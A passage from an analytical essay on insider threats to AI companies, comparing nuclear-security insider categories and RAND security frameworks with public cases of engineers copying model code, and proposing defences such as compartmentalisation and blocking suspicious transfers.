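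Coerced insiders may be especially hard to find, because the threat that made them cooperate can also keep them silent. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, in which thieves took the families of two managers hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. The bank was almost certain to notice the missing money, but a company might not notice that an engineer had been forced to copy a file, because the original would still be there. A foreign intelligence service would also train its recruits to avoid notice, and a government that discovered a recruit might prefer to keep the case secret.

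Unwitting insiders are probably missing because companies usually call it a hack when an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, and nobody then lists the employee in a study of insiders.

### Expert judgments about leaks

Security experts worry more about conversations than the public cases would suggest. Early work on AI company security concentrated on files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a weights file and proposed five levels of security. It ranked attackers by resources, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state with $1 billion, and put insiders in the middle category with cybercrime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

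RAND's July 2026 successor, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), applied the same approach to training methods and other know-how, and listed 44 ways to attack them. The twenty experts who contributed repeatedly named threats that work through people as the most serious. They thought an attacker with very limited resources could exploit former employees, and that a useful idea could leak in a phone call or at a party. The experts were judging what an attacker could do, so their views don't measure how often such leaks happen.

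A sceptic could reply that passive insiders are absent from the record because rivals seldom need them. A company that wants an engineer's knowledge can usually hire the engineer, which is legal and brings years of help instead of one conversation. Once hired, the engineer is no longer an insider at the old company. A short conversation may also leave out the details that make a method work. In the 1990 RAND study, illegal communication of information accounted for only 3 percent of the crimes, although it was hard to detect then too.

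This argument is good when applied to rival companies, especially in California. It is weaker for a foreign state, which may be unable to hire the engineer it wants and can threaten any of the engineer's relatives who live there. The available cases cannot settle the matter. A complete record of the incidents that several companies had investigated, including those they never reported, would be better evidence.

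The absence of violent insiders is more informative, because an assault has a victim and would be harder for a company to miss or keep quiet than a conversation. In the 1990 RAND study, 23 percent of the crimes were violent, and three quarters of those took place at guarded targets. Someone who steals cash from an armoured car may have to overcome a guard, but an engineer with a password can copy a file without confronting anyone.

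### Using the categories to choose defences

Each kind of insider calls for a different defence, so an AI company can use the categories as nuclear planners do, to prepare for different attackers. Download monitoring may catch an active insider but will not stop a passive one from revealing secrets over dinner. The main protection against that is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that each person knows only some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made compartmentalisation the central principle of their framework, but warned that the strictest versions would restrict researchers' travel and communication and change how a company operates.

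The categories are less helpful for sorting real cases, because they put 17 of the 19 people counted into one group. That group includes both Ding's year of uploads and Fraiture's alleged AirDrop transfer. The distinction between abrupt and protracted theft is more useful to a security team. A limit on large downloads might have stopped Levandowski, but it would probably have missed many of Ding's transfers.

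The categories are also hard to apply because they depend on intent, which a company cannot see when an employee opens a file. The IAEA's advice that investigators examine weak signals together is more useful, because signals that seem insignificant separately may indicate a malicious act when combined. Google, for example, could have compared Ding's upload from China in December 2023 with the door records that placed him in California.

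The nuclear guide also assumes that identifying a non-violent insider is enough to neutralise the threat. This makes sense if the insider gives up while the uranium is still inside the plant, but not if a file has already left the company. xAI identified Li 17 days after the alleged upload and still could not open the account that held its code. AI companies therefore need to block or delay suspicious transfers, because identifying the person afterwards may be too late.

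Careless employees do not fit the categories either. Bunn and Sagan criticised an earlier IAEA definition for treating every insider as malicious, and pointed out that people can cause serious harm through bad judgment. The current edition defines insiders more broadly, but a company that planned only for the edition's four categories would still be unprepared for an accident such as the release of Claude Code's source.

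A company could write its own design basis threat from the public cases and the kinds of cases they probably miss. The most realistic insider would be an engineer with wide access who copies files to a personal account, in one day or over two years, while planning to join or start a competitor. The company should also include a contractor who can reach a model, a researcher who describes an unpublished method to a rival, and an employee whose family someone has threatened. The public cases contain little or no evidence of the last two, but that isn't a good enough reason to leave them out.
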